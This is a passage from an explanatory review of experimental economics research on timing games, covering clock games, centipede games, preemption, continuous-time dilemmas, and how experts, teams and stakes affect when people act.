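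In theory, the two versions are the same game. A student waiting in a live round learns only that the market is still open. A plan to sell at period 81 matters only if the market is open at period 81, so learning this gives the student no reason to change it. Economists make the same argument about two kinds of auction, one in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, and one in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder pays their own bid. Yet laboratory bidders have behaved differently in the two.

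Kang's students also sold sooner in live rounds. The difference was highly significant (t = 5.32 with 62 degrees of freedom), which implies that the average gap was about two thirds of its standard deviation across students. Students sold before the crash in 57% of rounds in both versions, however, so the difference had little effect on outcomes.

Students moved too early in both versions. The time from the peak to the crash was shorter than it would have been if they had played the equilibrium strategy with the same signals.

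*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* (2010), by Kang, Deb Ray and Colin Camerer, also reports results from two groups of subjects, and probably draws on the same experiment. Its explanation is that anxiety grows after the signal arrives, so each further moment of waiting is harder to bear. A model that combines this anxiety with learning can reproduce the short waits, the even shorter waits after late signals, and the gap between live and committed play. That is a fair amount for one assumption to explain, but it isn't an independent test, because the researchers already knew the pattern they were explaining.

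Kang and Camerer (2018), in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*, tested the idea more directly by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under stress. Waits were again shorter in live rounds, and they were associated with measured anxiety. This is the best evidence that the feeling of waiting affects when people sell, but it doesn't establish that anxiety shortens waits. Skin conductance also rises with excitement, and a student who has already decided to sell may become tense because of the decision.

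### Games in which people wait too long

In the centipede game, players wait longer than theory predicts. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Two players, Ann and Ben, take turns, and the game starts with two piles of money, 40 cents and 10 cents. Ann can take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves Ben the smaller one, or she can pass. Each pass doubles both piles and gives the other player the choice. The table shows the version with four moves, which students in the experiment played 281 times.

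| Game ends when | Ann gets | Ben gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| Ben takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Ben takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

At move 4, Ben should take, because $3.20 is more than $1.60. Ann should expect this and take at move 3, and so on back to move 1, where she should take 40 cents. This is the reasoning that led both firms in the launch example to launch today. Yet across all the versions that McKelvey and Palfrey tried, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move, and in 23 games nobody ever took the money. (Later researchers have tried the game on chess experts.)

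The students took later than equilibrium predicts, but many took too early to earn the most money given how the others played. At move 2, Ben could take 80 cents, but passing was worth about $1.40 on average. Of the games that reached move 3, Ann took in about 65%, leaving Ben 40 cents, and in the rest he could take $3.20 at move 4. At move 3, Ann could take $1.60, but passing was worth about $2.20, because Ben passed at move 4 about a quarter of the time and left her with $6.40. The $2.20 figure depends on a small number of games in which Ben gave up $1.60 for nothing. Still, a student who wanted only money did best by passing until late in the game.

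McKelvey and Palfrey explained the passing by supposing that a small fraction of players, about 5%, are altruists who always pass. Ben can't tell whether Ann is one of them, so a selfish Ben gains by passing early on. A selfish Ann gains by passing too, since Ben may then think she is an altruist. A few altruists can therefore lead many selfish players to pass for a while, but the selfish players start to take as the piles grow.

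Ryan Murphy, Amnon Rapoport and James Parco studied a similar problem in real time in *The Breakdown of Cooperation in Iterative Real-Time Trust Dilemmas* (2006). A sum of money grows until one player stops the clock. That player gets the whole sum, and each of the others gets a fixed fraction of it. Suppose there are three players, the sum starts at $1 and doubles every ten seconds, and the fraction is a tenth. If the clock runs for 30 seconds, the player who stops it gets $8 and the other two get 80 cents each. But anyone who expects the others to stop at 30 seconds should stop at 29, and the same reasoning applies to earlier times, so in equilibrium the clock stops at once.

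Groups at first let the sum grow, as players did in the centipede game. When they repeated the game, cooperation broke down and players stopped the clock sooner. Practice had the opposite effect on lone investors and clock-game traders, who became more patient. In each case they moved towards the equilibrium or the best plan.

### Fighting early when it pays to wait

One experiment produced both immediate action and long waits by changing a single payoff. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave each player a private strength between 0 and 1,000 and ten seconds to fight, flee or wait. The winner of a battle earned 10 points and the loser lost 10. A player who fled earned nothing, and the opponent earned 10 points plus a bonus of −6, 6 or 12, depending on the session. The 360 subjects, at the University of Amsterdam, played 40 rounds each. Half played a version without the clock,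 in which both players chose to fight or flee.

If the bonus is −6, a strong player earns 10 by winning a battle but only 4 if the rival escapes. Strong players should therefore attack at once and weak players should run at once, each trying to act before the other. Subjects learned this quickly, taking an average of 0.4 seconds to act in the first ten rounds and 0.2 seconds in the last ten.

With a positive bonus, a strong player would rather the rival fled. Nobody should fight before the last moment, and players should flee only at that moment or just before it. Subjects waited much longer, about 3.5 seconds on average with a bonus of 6 and 4 seconds with a bonus of 12, and they waited longer with practice. Weaker players also escaped more often when there was a clock. With a bonus of 12, they escaped in 45% of pairs, compared with 18% without a clock.

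Yet a sizeable minority attacked in the first second, even after many rounds, which lowered their earnings. The strongest possible player would have earned 14% more by waiting to fight at the end when the bonus was 6, and 42% more when it was 12.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested several possible reasons for early attacks. If subjects attacked early because they enjoyed winning a fight or controlling the outcome, they should have done so less often when it cost them more, but early attacks were about as common with a bonus of 12 as with 6. Subjects who disliked risk were less likely to attack early. The time steps of a fifth of a second might have led to slips, so the researchers ran an online follow-up with 168 subjects and four steps of five seconds, and the early attacks persisted. Direct measures of how much subjects enjoyed winning didn't predict early attacks, but mistakes in the test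 questions before the game did.

The researchers conjecture that some people arrive with a general rule that it pays to strike first. Such a rule would be hard to unlearn in this game because a subject who attacks at once never sees what would have happened after a wait, whereas a lone investor who takes the prize early does.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) also tested whether people attack at the right time, but in two stages instead of on a clock. One player is strong at first and weak later, and only this declining player can start a war. In each stage, the rising player offers a share of a prize worth 1, and the declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a war gets both prizes, and each side pays a cost.

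Suppose the declining player would win a war now with probability 0.8, at a cost of 0.3. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. The rising player can offer at most 1 today and cannot credibly promise to share tomorrow's prize, because by then it will be the stronger player. The declining player should therefore attack immediately, although both would do better under an enforceable peace deal. If war cost 0.7, fighting would be worth only 0.9, and an offer of 0.9 today would keep the peace.

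In theory, a change in the odds or the cost of fighting switches the outcome from certain war to certain peace. In the experiment, wars did become less common when the shift in power was smaller or the rising player could make a binding promise, but by much less than predicted. Messages between the players and repeated play with the same partner also reduced the number of wars. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated them if the first offer was generous. The rising player can't attack, so nobody in this game has to fear being struck first. The game tests whether people act before their position gets worse, and many evidently did not act as the theory predicted.

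### Testing the explanations

Players were early in some of these games and late in others, which is awkward for any explanation that works in only one direction.

| Game | When theory says to move | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Lone investor, 18% markup | Fairly soon | About right |
| Lone investor, larger markups | Later | Too early, less so with practice |
| Clock game, 50-period window | 5 periods after the signal | Probably too late (about 11) |
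| Clock game, 90-period window | 23 periods after the signal | Probably too early (about 17) |
| Centipede game and trust dilemma | At once | Too late |
| Fight or Flight, negative bonus | At once | Almost at once |
| Fight or Flight, positive bonus | At or near the end | Often too early |

Censoring explains only part of the apparent haste. With the 80% prize, lone investors' recorded markups were 44 points too low, and accounting for the prizes that vanished reduces the shortfall to 19 points. In Kang's committed rounds, the computer recorded every planned selling time, and an analysis using all of them gave qualitatively the same results. In the centipede game, censoring hides lateness instead. A game that ends at move 2 doesn't show how long Ann would have kept passing, so players were, if anything, later than the table suggests.

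**Risk aversion** is the usual first guess. A risk-averse person should take a smaller sure profit, which fits lone investors who act early. Oprea and colleagues represent risk aversion as an extra chance that the prize will vanish. If we set that chance so that the best markup for the 80% prize falls to the observed 61%, the best markups for the other three prizes become 16%, 36% and 44%. Students averaged 18%, 32% and 34%. So risk aversion could account for a good part of the early investment, which is more than the researchers allow, but it predicts a clear gap between the two middle prizes that didn't appear. It also doesn't explain why markups rose with practice, unless students became more willing to take risks during the session.

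Risk aversion explains behavior less well in other games. The clock game offers the same gamble whether students play live or commit in advance, so risk aversion doesn't explain why they sold sooner live. In the centipede game, passing puts a sure sum at risk, so a player who dislikes risk should take early. In Fight or Flight, more risk-averse subjects fled earlier in the main experiment, but the follow-up didn't replicate this.

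**Anxiety** can explain why people play two versions of a game with the same payoffs differently, which risk aversion cannot. It is less useful for predicting whether people will be early or late overall. Waiting in the trust dilemma should be at least as tense as waiting in a clock game, since any rival may stop the clock at any moment, yet people still waited too long. Anxiety may have shortened their waits, but nobody can move earlier than the start, so the results could not have shown this effect. An experiment that let groups play the trust dilemma both live and by committing in advance would be a better test.

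**Beliefs about rivals** can push in either direction. A trader who thinks the others are about to sell should sell first, and a centipede player who thinks the other will pass should pass. Only this one of the five explanations accounts for the centipede game, where passing was profitable given what the opponents did. But beliefs about rivals can't be the original source of haste, because lone investors had no rivals, and Kang's computers were patient and behaved the same way in live and committed rounds. Beliefs are more likely to amplify whatever timing people start with.

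**Errors** can only be late if players should in theory move at once, and only early if they should wait until the end. Errors alone would therefore produce late moves in the trust dilemma and early attacks in Fight or Flight, even if players had no bias towards moving late or early.

Simple random error does not fit the centipede game results well. If players had tossed a coin at each move, half the games would have ended at move 1, but only 7% of the four-move games did. More plausibly, people adjust their timing in the right direction but not far enough. When the prize changed, lone investors made about two thirds of the adjustment they should have made. Clock-game traders should have waited 18 periods less with the shorter window, and the corrected estimates suggest that they waited about 6 periods less. Adjusting too little would make people move too early where a long wait is best and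 too late where a short wait is best.

Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021), in *Learning to hesitate*, found the same pattern in a task without rivals. Subjects chose between options of uncertain value and could first wait for more information. They gathered too much when they should have gathered little, and too little when they should have gathered a lot. In an earlier version, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) estimated that these mistakes cost subjects 10% to 25% of the pay they could have earned.

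Under-adjustment is also consistent with the median error of zero that Oprea and colleagues found in the war of attrition with private costs, because a median across many different costs could hide subjects who left too late at high costs and too early at low ones. The preemption experiment is harder to reconcile with under-adjustment. Students began with almost exactly the right markups and then cut them too far, so they moved away from the equilibrium with practice.

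The lone investors' reactions suggest why. They cut their markups after losing a prize and raised them after taking one too early, and these reactions roughly balanced. Investors with rivals lose a prize more often than they take one too early, and in the preemption experiment Anderson and colleagues could detect only the reaction to losing.

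## Seeing rivals move and reacting to them

In the clock game, students who saw a rival sell rushed to sell too. Seeing rivals' moves can also make people hold back. Friedman and Oprea (2012) introduce their experiment on fast reactions, in *A Continuous Dilemma*, with the example of American airlines, which in the early 1990s began using a computer system called ATPCO to change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. An airline that cuts its fares gains little if its rivals can match the cut almost immediately. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier for airlines to keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

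### Why a fast answer removes the reward for going first

In the launch example, a firm that launches alone in month 11 earns $65 million, while two firms that wait out the year earn $35 million each. If each firm can launch the moment it sees the other launch, the firm that moves in month 11 must split the $65 million and earns only $32.5 million. Neither firm gains by going early, so both can wait.

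*Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1989) develops a general theory of games in which players can react to a move instantly. It does this by treating continuous time as a series of infinitely fine steps.

In the launch game, waiting the full year is then an equilibrium, but so is any earlier date. If one firm is going to launch in month 4, the other has to match it and might as well plan to launch then too. Simon and Stinchcombe chose among the equilibria by ruling out any plan that never does better than some other plan and sometimes does worse. Suppose both firms always match a launch at once. The market then opens on the earlier of the two planned dates, and both firms earn more the later that is. A firm therefore never does worse by planning to wait the full year than by planning an earlier launch, and it does better if its rival also plans to launch after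 that earlier date.

In theory, many launch dates are possible in equilibrium when firms react instantly, but with any reaction lag, however short, the only equilibrium is immediate launch. If a rival needs one day to respond, a firm that launches a day before the end of the year takes the whole market, so the planned dates unravel back to today as before.

Real people always react with a lag, so this could make the theory of instant reactions useless for predicting what they do. But Simon and Stinchcombe also proved that each equilibrium with instant reactions has a close counterpart when the steps are very short. In this near-equilibrium, players could gain only a tiny amount by changing their plans, so those who ignore tiny gains might still wait.

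### Removing the reaction lag in the laboratory

Calford and Oprea (2017) reported the first direct test of this theory in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*. The details below come from an earlier version of the study in Calford's doctoral thesis (2016).

Pairs of students each decided when to enter a market during a period that usually lasted 60 seconds. If both entered at the same moment, each earned 120(1 − t) − 100(1 − t)² points, where t is the fraction of the period that had passed. This amount was 20 points at the start, rose to 36 after 24 seconds, and then fell. A student who entered first earned more than if both had entered at that moment, and the other student earned less. The gap grew until the second student entered.

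For example, if Ben plans to enter at 24 seconds, Ann can enter half a second earlier. The payoff formula then gives her 39.3 points and Ben 35.5, instead of 36 each.

Calford and Oprea compared three kinds of time:

- In stepped time, the period had fifteen steps of four seconds. Students chose at each step whether to enter and saw the other's choice only when the step ended.
- In ordinary real time, students could enter at any moment, and their natural reaction lag was about half a second.
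- In frozen time, the clock stopped for five seconds when one student entered. If the other student entered during the freeze, the computer treated the two entries as simultaneous.

The freeze was about ten times as long as the usual reaction lag, so everybody had time to respond to a rival's entry. Students read in the instructions, reprinted in Calford and Oprea (2017), *Supplement to “Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty”*, that both players would earn the same amount if the second entered during the freeze, so they didn't have to discover for themselves that going first would gain them nothing against a rival who responded.

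The researchers also ran the real-time game at three speeds. A half-second reaction lag is 5% of a 10-second period but less than 0.2% of a 280-second one, so slowing the game made the lag less important without changing how fast people react.

In all, 274 students took part at the University of British Columbia in 2014. Each session had 30 periods, and students had a new, anonymous partner in each period. They earned $26.68 on average, including $5 for showing up.

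| Version | Lag as a share of the period | Gain from entering just before a rival who enters at the best moment | Median entry, share of the period | Points each if both enter then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second steps | 6.7% | 26 points | 0% | 20 |
| Real time, 10 seconds | 5% | 20 points | 2% | 22 |
| Real time, 60 seconds | 0.8% | 3 points | 19% | 32 |
| Real time, 280 seconds | 0.2% | 0.7 points | 33% | 35 |
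| Frozen time, 60 seconds | 0% | None | 39% | 36 |

The median entry times allow for censoring, and the gains and points follow from the payoff formula.

Almost everyone entered at the first opportunity in stepped time, but in frozen time almost everyone waited until about 24 seconds, the entry time that paid the pair the most. In theory, any entry time up to 24 seconds was an equilibrium in frozen time, so the students' tendency to choose the latest one supports Simon and Stinchcombe's way of choosing among equilibria.

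In equilibrium, students should have entered at once at all three speeds, but they did so only in the 10-second game. The median student waited about 11 seconds in the 60-second game and about 91 seconds in the 280-second game. As the lag became less important, entry moved steadily towards the best joint moment instead of making the predicted jump. This ordering was statistically significant even when Calford and Oprea used one median per session (p < 0.001).

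Students also responded sensibly when a rival entered. In both stepped and frozen time, more than 95% of second movers entered at the first opportunity. Waiting would only have lost them points, so their quick entry suggests that they understood the game.

One weakness of the comparison between speeds is that students had less practice at the slow game. The same students played the 10-second and 280-second games, in blocks of three slow periods followed by seven fast ones. They played only nine slow periods, compared with 30 periods of the 60-second game in its own sessions. If players learn to stop waiting, they had less chance to do so in the slow game. But Calford and Oprea found no drift towards the equilibrium in the 60-second game either, even after dozens of periods.

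### Why play changed gradually

In equilibrium, each player knows what the other will do. Calford and Oprea argue that the students didn't, and that this strategic uncertainty explains why their waits grew gradually as the lag shrank.

Suppose Ann is playing the 60-second game and is deciding whether to enter now or wait for 24 seconds, following at once if Ben goes first. Ben has the same two options. Her points are:

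| | Ben waits | Ben enters now |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: Ann enters now | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| At the start: Ann waits | 36.0 | 19.8 |
| At 12 seconds: Ann enters now | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| At 12 seconds: Ann waits | 36.0 | 31.6 |

At the start, waiting could gain Ann 12 points and lose her only about 0.2, so she should wait even if she thinks there is just a 2% chance that Ben will. By 12 seconds, she could gain almost nothing by waiting and could lose about as much, so she should wait only if Ben is more likely than not to wait.

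Ann's reaction lag determines how soon this point comes. With a 10-second period, Ann earns 43.5 points by entering at the start against a patient Ben, but only 36 by waiting with him. She should enter immediately whatever he does. With a freeze, until 24 seconds have passed, waiting is always at least as good as entering.

Calford and Oprea calculated when entering becomes the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to wait or enter. This point came 0% of the way through the period in the 10-second game, 20% in the 60-second game, 31% in the 280-second game and 40% in the frozen game. The median student entered at 2%, 19%, 33% and 39%, respectively.

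A 50% belief is an arbitrary cutoff, so they also tested three simple rules for players who have no idea what their rivals will do. The most accurate rule was to choose the moment that minimizes the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a player earns and the most they could have earned against that rival.

In the 60-second game, a player who enters after 6 seconds could regret it by about 8.5 points, if the rival would have waited until 24 seconds. A player whose rival enters first at that moment has a regret of only about 3.6 points, so it is better to wait. The regret from entering shrinks as time passes, while the regret from the rival entering first barely changes. The two are equal at about 12 seconds, at roughly 3.7 points each, so a player following the rule enters then.

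This rule can also explain why practice didn't make students enter sooner. A student who always enters at 12 seconds never learns whether the rival would have waited until 24, because the game has already ended, so the largest possible regret stays the same. The rival's planned entry time is censored for the players as well as for the experimenters.

Calford and Oprea applied these rules after seeing their results, which makes a good fit weaker evidence. But the rules have no adjustable parameters, and another pair of treatments gave a further check. They cut the profit from being alone in the market by about two thirds. In stepped time, going first was still profitable enough that immediate entry remained the equilibrium, but the regret rule predicted entry 20% of the way through the period. The median entry time moved from 0% to about 20%. In frozen time, the rule's prediction and the median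 both stayed at about 40%.

### Cooperation when defection can be answered

Friedman and Oprea studied the same question in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if both defect. Two students played for 60 seconds and could switch between the two actions at any time. They earned points continuously. While both cooperated, each earned 10 points a minute. A student who defected while the other cooperated earned 14 or 18 points a minute, and the other earned nothing. While both defected, each earned 4 or 8 points a minute.

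Players in this game choose what to do as well as when, so it isn't strictly a timing game. But most pairs soon settled into cooperation, and from then on the only question was when one of them would stop cooperating.

The researchers compared continuous play with a version divided into eight steps and a one-shot version in which only each student's final choice counted. Each student faced a new partner every period. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after the first 12 periods.

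| Rate for defecting alone | Rate when both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

The median student responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds. With rates of 18 and 4, defecting against a cooperative partner therefore earns about 0.08 extra points before the partner responds, worth less than half a cent. If both then defect for the remaining 30 seconds, the defector loses 3 points. With eight steps, the partner can't respond until the next step, so a defector gains 1 point. With two steps left, that gain is larger than the 0.75 points the defector loses when both defect in the last step.

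Cooperation unravelled very little in the continuous version. In 48% of cases, cooperation never broke down after it started, and in another 30% it broke down once, usually two or three seconds before the end. Students had more than 30 periods to learn to defect earlier, but the median pair kept cooperating until almost the end.

Players could reverse a defection, unlike entry into a market, and this helped pairs recover from mistakes and tests of each other's attention. When someone defected with more than ten seconds left, the defector went back to cooperating in 82% of cases, and the partner offered to resume cooperation in another 16%. In fewer than 2% of cases, the pair stayed in mutual defection.

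Friedman and Oprea used a near-equilibrium model to predict how the length of the lag would affect cooperation. Write τ for the lag as a share of the period, x for the rate when defecting alone and y for the rate when both defect. The median share of time spent cooperating should be

1 − √2 × τ × x/(10 − y).

With rates of 18 and 4, this gives 47% for eight steps and 93% for sixty one-second steps. They developed the formula after the first round of experiments and tested it in three new sessions, dividing the period into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps. Cooperation never became established with two or four steps. With more steps it rose almost as the formula predicted, and with one-second steps it was close to its level in continuous time.

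The formula makes strong assumptions, including that everybody starts out cooperating and has the same reaction lag, and Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other near-equilibria exist. Still, its success in the new sessions is better evidence than a fit to old data would be. Calford and Oprea's regret rule also closely matched the times at which cooperation ended in these sessions.

In the continuous version, students could gain at most a cent by defecting, so they had little reason to look for such gains. An experiment with larger payments could show whether people ignore a small gain because it is a small share of their earnings or because it is only a cent or so.

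### When moving first brings no advantage

Seeing someone move can also encourage others to follow, even when there is no race to move first. Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, studied games in which entering pays only if enough others enter too, as when speculators attack a currency. Students played in groups of ten. Those who stayed out earned 20 points, while those who entered earned a prize of 10 to 90 points if enough students had entered by the end, and nothing otherwise. Higher prizes required fewer entrants, with a prize of 50 requiring five.

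Some groups made one simultaneous choice. Others played over ten rounds, saw after each round how many players had entered, and could not withdraw after entering. In theory, the two versions should have produced very different results. When entries are visible, an early entrant can encourage the rest to follow, so the best equilibrium is for everyone to enter immediately whenever the prize is more than 20. For the simultaneous game, Duffy and Ochs tested a theory in which players act as if they were slightly unsure of the prize. It predicts entry only at prizes of 42 or more.

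The experiment involved 520 students. The average threshold was about 30 when groups chose simultaneously and about 28 when they chose over ten rounds. With a fee of half a point for each round of delay, it was about 26. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each version had only six sessions, so a gap of a few points would have been hard to detect. With a payment of 50 for staying out, the thresholds were about 52 and 50.

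Seeing others enter affected when students entered. When the prize was between 30 and 35, which required eight or nine entrants, only about three of the ten students entered in the first round, but almost seven had entered by the last. Some students evidently waited to see what others did. The delay fee raised first-round entry to about six, but raised total entry by the last round only to just under eight.

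Students in this experiment hesitated because entering was risky if too few others followed. They lost nothing when another student entered first, so they had no reason to rush.

### When a visible move starts a rush

Three conditions decide whether seeing rivals move makes people hastier or more patient.

Quick reactions can give players a reason to wait if they can undo the first mover's gain. In frozen time, a second student could enter at the same moment and leave the first with nothing extra. In the clock game, no later sale could take the high price away from the first seller, so quick reactions gave nobody a reason to wait. The same would be true of the prize in the preemption experiment.

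To deter an early move, the threat of a response also has to be believable. In Calford and Oprea's game, the second student always did best by following at once, and nearly everyone did. If following were expensive, the first mover might expect the rival not to follow, and so move early.

**How fast rivals can respond.** The effect of a response lag depends on how quickly the first mover's advantage builds up. A half-second lag eliminated patience in a 10-second game but left most of it intact in a 280-second one. Reducing the profit from being alone in the market had a similar effect to shortening the lag, since students waited longer even in four-second steps. A lag of months could therefore matter less where a few months' lead is worth little than a lag of days where the first few days decide who gets the market.

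A rival's move can reveal private information. In the clock game, a sale was evidence that the asset was overpriced, so it gave traders without a signal a reason to sell besides the competition for the remaining places. In Calford and Oprea's game, both students knew all the payoffs from the start, so an entry revealed nothing about the market. Before anyone moves, keeping information private can slow a race, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent model. The first move reveals some of that information and can speed up the race.

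The clock game differs from the entry game in both the first condition and the third, so comparing them can't show how much of the rush came from each. An experiment could separate them by freezing the clock after the first sale and letting the other traders sell at the same price. The first seller would then have no head start, but the sale would still reveal that the asset was overpriced. If students still rushed, the information alone would be enough to cause the rush.

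## Experts, teams, large stakes and long races

Most players in the experiments so far were university students who earned between $15 and $27 for a session of an hour or two. Outside the laboratory, committees of specialists with far more at stake often choose when to act. Researchers have varied these conditions mainly in the centipede game, in which students usually pass at first, although in theory the first player should take the money at once.

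### Chess players who stopped and chess players who didn't

Working backwards from the end of a game is a large part of chess, so strong chess players should find the centipede game's logic easy. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, tested this at chess tournaments. In their six-move version, Ann gets $4 and Ben $1 if she takes at move 1. If she passes, Ben can take $8 and leave her $2. The larger and smaller amounts both double with every pass, and if nobody takes, Ann gets $256 and Ben $64.

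In 69% of the 211 pairs of chess players, the first player took at once. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, a 2020 teaching notebook that reanalyses Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data, breaks the pairs down by chess title. All 26 grandmasters (the highest title) took at move 1, as did 22 of the 29 international masters and 11 of the 15 federation masters. The rate for everyone else was a little over 60%. Among the students they tested for comparison, it was 7.5%.

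Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the experiment at two American tournaments, with the same payoffs, and got the opposite result.

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who played | 211 | 102 |
| Games that ended at move 1 | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who took at move 1 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

Skill can't explain this difference, because it is largest among players with the same title.

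Levitt and colleagues also directly measured how well their subjects could reason backwards. Each pair played two rounds of "race to 100", in which players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If the numbers run from 1 to 9, the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Because one player's win is the other's loss, neither trust nor generosity affects the right move.

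In 57% of pairs, a player found the solution at the first opportunity by bringing the total to 10. When the numbers ran from 1 to 10, the first player could win by choosing 1 and then reaching 12, 23, 34 and so on, but only 13% did so. How well the chess players played evidently depended on small details of the game, such as whether the winning totals were round numbers.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version, so they understood how to solve a game by reasoning backwards from the end. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none of the ten took the money at move 1. Over the whole game, the fifteen took the money on only 17% of their turns, about as rarely as the players who had shown no ability to reason backwards.

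Passing was the right choice if they wanted to earn money. Ann earns $4 if she takes now. If she passes and plans to take at move 3, she earns $2 if Ben takes at move 2 and $16 if he doesn't. Passing therefore earns her more on average unless she is more than 86% sure that Ben will take. In the American experiment, first players who passed at move 1 earned an average of $44.85.

The 86% cutoff also casts some doubt on whether the players who took at once were maximizing their earnings. In the notebook's figures, an international or federation master passed at move 1 in eleven games. Ben took at move 2 in eight of them, and the other three ended at move 3, so the masters averaged $5.82. Eleven games are too few to show whether passing raised or lowered their earnings.

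The simplest reading is that each group played sensibly given what it expected of its opponents. Taking is close to the best reply when nearly everyone takes, but it forfeits substantial earnings when nearly everyone passes. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory sessions support this reading. The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that students who played against chess players reached the equilibrium outcome ten times as often as students who played against each other. The students facing chess players were no better at logic, but they had reason to expect their opponents to play differently.

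*Social Centipedes* reports a one-shot centipede experiment in which players passed for longer when their partner belonged to a different group. The researchers argue that people find members of their own group more predictable, and that taking is worthwhile only when a player is very confident about what the partner will do.

This leaves open why the two sets of chess players expected different things. Levitt and colleagues followed the earlier procedure closely, with a few exceptions. They had each pair play all three games together, but players didn't know this in advance, and among pairs who played the centipede game first, only 1.9% took at move 1. They also didn't tell players that their opponents played chess, although at a chess tournament most would have guessed.

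They suggest that cooperation is normal in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree before a game to draw or to split the prize money. One grandmaster explained that he would have stopped against an enemy, but "this man is my friend". However, if such deals are common throughout tournament chess, they should have encouraged passing in the earlier experiment too, and the question remains unresolved.

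Researchers have had a similar dispute about experts in randomizing. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2007 that soccer players, who must be unpredictable when taking penalties, played almost exactly the equilibrium mixture in the laboratory. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley tested students, bridge professionals, top poker players and American professional soccer players, and found that the choices of all four groups were generally not close to the equilibrium. Professionals with experience in randomizing might therefore do no better than students in a laboratory silent duel.

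### Teams

Gary Bornstein, Tamar Kugler and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2004) had either two individuals or two teams of three play the centipede game. The teams took the money significantly earlier than individuals, though they still passed more than in equilibrium. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) review this experiment along with 25 years of research on team decisions in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*

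A player may pass to invest in the other side's goodwill, to be generous or by mistake. To rule out the first motive, Bornstein and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the pile stayed the same size, so passing couldn't make both sides richer. Teams again took earlier than individuals did, and the researchers concluded that teams were less altruistic and less prone to errors.

Research on the prisoner's dilemma, where teams defect more often than individuals, suggests further reasons why teams might strike early. Team members can support each other in a selfish choice, and outsiders can't tell who proposed it. Teams may also expect worse of their opponents. Kugler and colleagues describe experiments in which teams expected less back than individuals did when they entrusted money to another player. A team that expects its rivals to strike early has a reason to strike earlier itself.

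Teams also learn faster. In a guessing game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Anyone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, but if everyone does that, the best choice is 22. This reasoning continues down to zero, much like the unravelling in the launch game. Teams and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but teams then moved towards zero more quickly. Teams may therefore have little advantage in decisions they make only once.

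The evidence from more competitive settings is mixed. In some auctions for prizes of uncertain value, teams were more likely than individuals to bid too much, but in a similar company-takeover experiment they bid more sensibly. A laboratory stock market also had fewer price bubbles when teams traded.

In decisions without rivals, teams were more likely than individuals to keep putting money into a failing project. A team with this habit might stay too long in a war of attrition. Bornstein's teams exited early, but such stubbornness had no role in their game, so their exits are a poor guide to how long teams would hold out.

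### Larger stakes and more players

Multiplying every payoff in the centipede game by ten doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about average earnings. Ann still needs to be 86% sure that Ben will take on his next move for taking to be her better choice. If larger stakes change behaviour, they must do it another way, perhaps by making generosity more expensive or risk more unpleasant.

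Larger stakes change behaviour. In earlier experiments with three players, many repetitions with changing partners, and unusually high stakes, play came close to the equilibrium. In *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust*, Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002) reduced the stakes and kept the other conditions the same, and players passed much more.

Cox and James (2015) changed the original 1992 experiment one feature at a time, over ten rounds, in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*. Even with the original design, their subjects moved towards taking at once somewhat faster than the 1992 students had. Subjects took earlier when the stakes were higher, and when the player who didn't take was paid nothing. A 10-second time limit had at most a subtle effect, and showing the game as a clock instead of a tree of choices made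 little difference.

The effect of paying the loser nothing matches the arithmetic. In the version with a first prize of $4, Ann risks getting $0 instead of $2 if she passes, so she should take if she is more than 75% sure that Ben will take next. When the loser is paid, she should take only if she is more than 86% sure.

High stakes alone don't guarantee early moves. In the chess experiment of Levitt and colleagues, the player with the last move could take $128 or pass and keep $64, and 37% of those who got that far passed. These players played the game only once. In the experiments of Parco and colleagues and of Cox and James, subjects played repeatedly, so large stakes may work partly by speeding up learning. An experiment that compared high and low stakes, both in a single round and in a long series, would test this.

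In the preemption experiment, too, markups came closer to the equilibrium when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to the choices with more money at stake.

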